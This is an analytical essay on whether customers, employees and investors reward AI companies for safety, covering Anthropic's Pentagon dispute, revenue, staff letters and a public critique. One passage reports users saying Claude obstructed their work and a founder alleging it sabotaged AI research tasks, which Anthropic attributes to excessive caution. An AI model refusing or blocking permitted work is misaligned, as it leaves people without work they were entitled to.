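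The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

The lost contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within six months, that would have been about 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports for the first half of 2026. The threat to its other business was much larger. Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. It also told investors in October that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

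TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter asking them to resist. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, a less reliable source, says OpenAI signed a military deal on the day the letter appeared. A deal alone doesn't prove that OpenAI allowed the two uses Anthropic had refused, because OpenAI could have negotiated its own limits. But if a government can easily replace a supplier that refuses its terms, it has little reason to accept that supplier's limits.

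Claude wasn't easy to replace, though. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the military was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran a month after the designation. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because its product was hard to do without and most of its revenue came from other customers. A smaller company with one large government contract might have given in.

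### What other customers paid for

The dispute did not stop Anthropic's growth. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation. Some customers may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal, but new models could also explain the growth. Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributed mainly to disappointing Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI.

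Revenue is also a poor measure of what consumers did, because it combines their subscriptions with sales to businesses. Daily downloads and cancellations for Claude and ChatGPT around 27 February would be much better. If Claude gained users within days in countries where the dispute was big news, but not where few people heard about it, the refusal would be the likely reason. An observer would also need to check whether the new users were still paying six months later.

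Two events in February make it harder to study whether customers and staff reward safety. On the 24th Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and three days later it became famous for refusing the Pentagon. Comparing its sales or job applications in January and April will show only the combined effect of a retreat on safety and a costly stand for it.

Many customers seem to care more about price and performance than about safety. By August, cheap, freely downloadable models were processing more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for developers, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still got nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers will pay extra for some tasks. The figures don't show whether they were paying for safety or only for performance.

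Customers can also see a safeguard as a defect. In RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, several users complain that Claude obstructed their work, and one startup founder accuses it of sabotaging AI research tasks. Anthropic denied any sabotage and blamed mistakes and excessive caution, but it confirmed that it had limited some of the research abilities of Claude Fable 5.2 that could greatly speed up AI development. Such a limit may benefit the public, but it makes the product less useful to the customers who run into it.

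Customers are likely to pay more readily for reliability and security than for protection against catastrophes. A bank benefits directly if an AI agent doesn't leak its records or act without permission. If the same model refuses to help make a virus, the bank benefits hardly more than anyone else.

### Staff who leave and staff who sign

AI companies can't easily replace their best researchers, so those researchers have more influence than most employees. Several resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI dissolved the team. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports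 that current and former staff then asked for protection from retaliation, because confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies.

Such departures punish a company by taking away skilled people, and they reward the rival that hires them. But they also leave fewer people at the original company to object to its next decision. If the ten most worried members of a team of 50 leave, the team's managers may face less opposition.

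Anthropic has lost people for similar reasons. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies over three years, said in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic because both were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). One resignation is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, but it does show that a good reputation for safety can create expectations that the company then fails to meet.

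Far more employees have signed letters than have resigned. On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

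Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by that evening:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and some of the Google signatories may work outside DeepMind. Still, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, and small errors in the headcounts wouldn't remove that gap.

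This is what we would expect if Anthropic's reputation attracts people who worry about AI, but there are at least two other possible explanations. People may become more worried after joining Anthropic, where colleagues discuss the danger more, or they may feel safer signing there than they would elsewhere. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the saved list withheld their names, so some probably thought signing could hurt their careers.

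The letter put little direct pressure on the companies. It asked the government to act, and the signatories did not threaten to leave. Executives could sign it without promising to change anything at their own company. The letter about military contracts was more demanding because it asked employers to turn down business, but if OpenAI signed its deal that same day, the letter had no time to influence the decision.

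Amodei's claim that Anthropic's practices win over recruits would be much easier to judge with hiring data. A company could publish the share of its job offers that candidates accept, and the share of those who decline that go to each competitor. If safety reputation affects hiring, Anthropic's acceptance rate should have fallen after a well-publicised retreat on safety, relative to that of rivals offering similar pay. It should have fallen most among safety researchers and hardly at all among accountants. Exit interviews would help too, though people who leave for more money may say they left on principle.

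Someone who joined Anthropic for its safety work may now own shares worth millions of dollars, and a long pause in AI development could reduce their value. That person may still support a pause, but could lose much more money from one than when the company was small.

### A public attack on a safety reputation

A reputation for safety can help a company only while people believe it is deserved. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public.

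*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three charges behind the statement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The prospectus supports this fairly well. According to Mint, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Someone can consistently believe that a technology is dangerous and that they should be first to build it, but outsiders understandably find that argument convenient for the company making it.

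The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February, is true. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" goes too far, since Anthropic explained the change in a public post and the press covered it widely.

The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is harder to assess. Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, a milder law. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that wanted no regulation would have opposed both bills. Seeing its private proposals to lawmakers would help settle this, especially any that went further than its public letters.

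At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement when it appeared, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Agreement among people with such different views makes the charge of inconsistency more credible. Their agreement is less helpful for deciding what Anthropic should do instead, because Verdon and Tegmark would presumably give opposite answers.

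Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf's Hugging Face distributes open models that compete with Claude. But Tegmark's institute had given Anthropic the highest grade in its summer index. That grade was a C+, so he can consistently believe that Anthropic did better than the other companies and still did badly.

Tegmark urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". The share sale went ahead the next day, but this is a poor test of whether investors cared. The press had already reported a price of $83 a share when the statement came out, so most buyers had probably decided by then.

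Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. We can infer little from this, because American securities rules restrict what companies can say around a share sale, and Anthropic had cited those rules in October when it declined to answer the Los Angeles Times. Amodei's essay of 30 November addressed the company's record, though not as a direct reply. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but said that at other times it does not, and that it has sometimes had no real choice.
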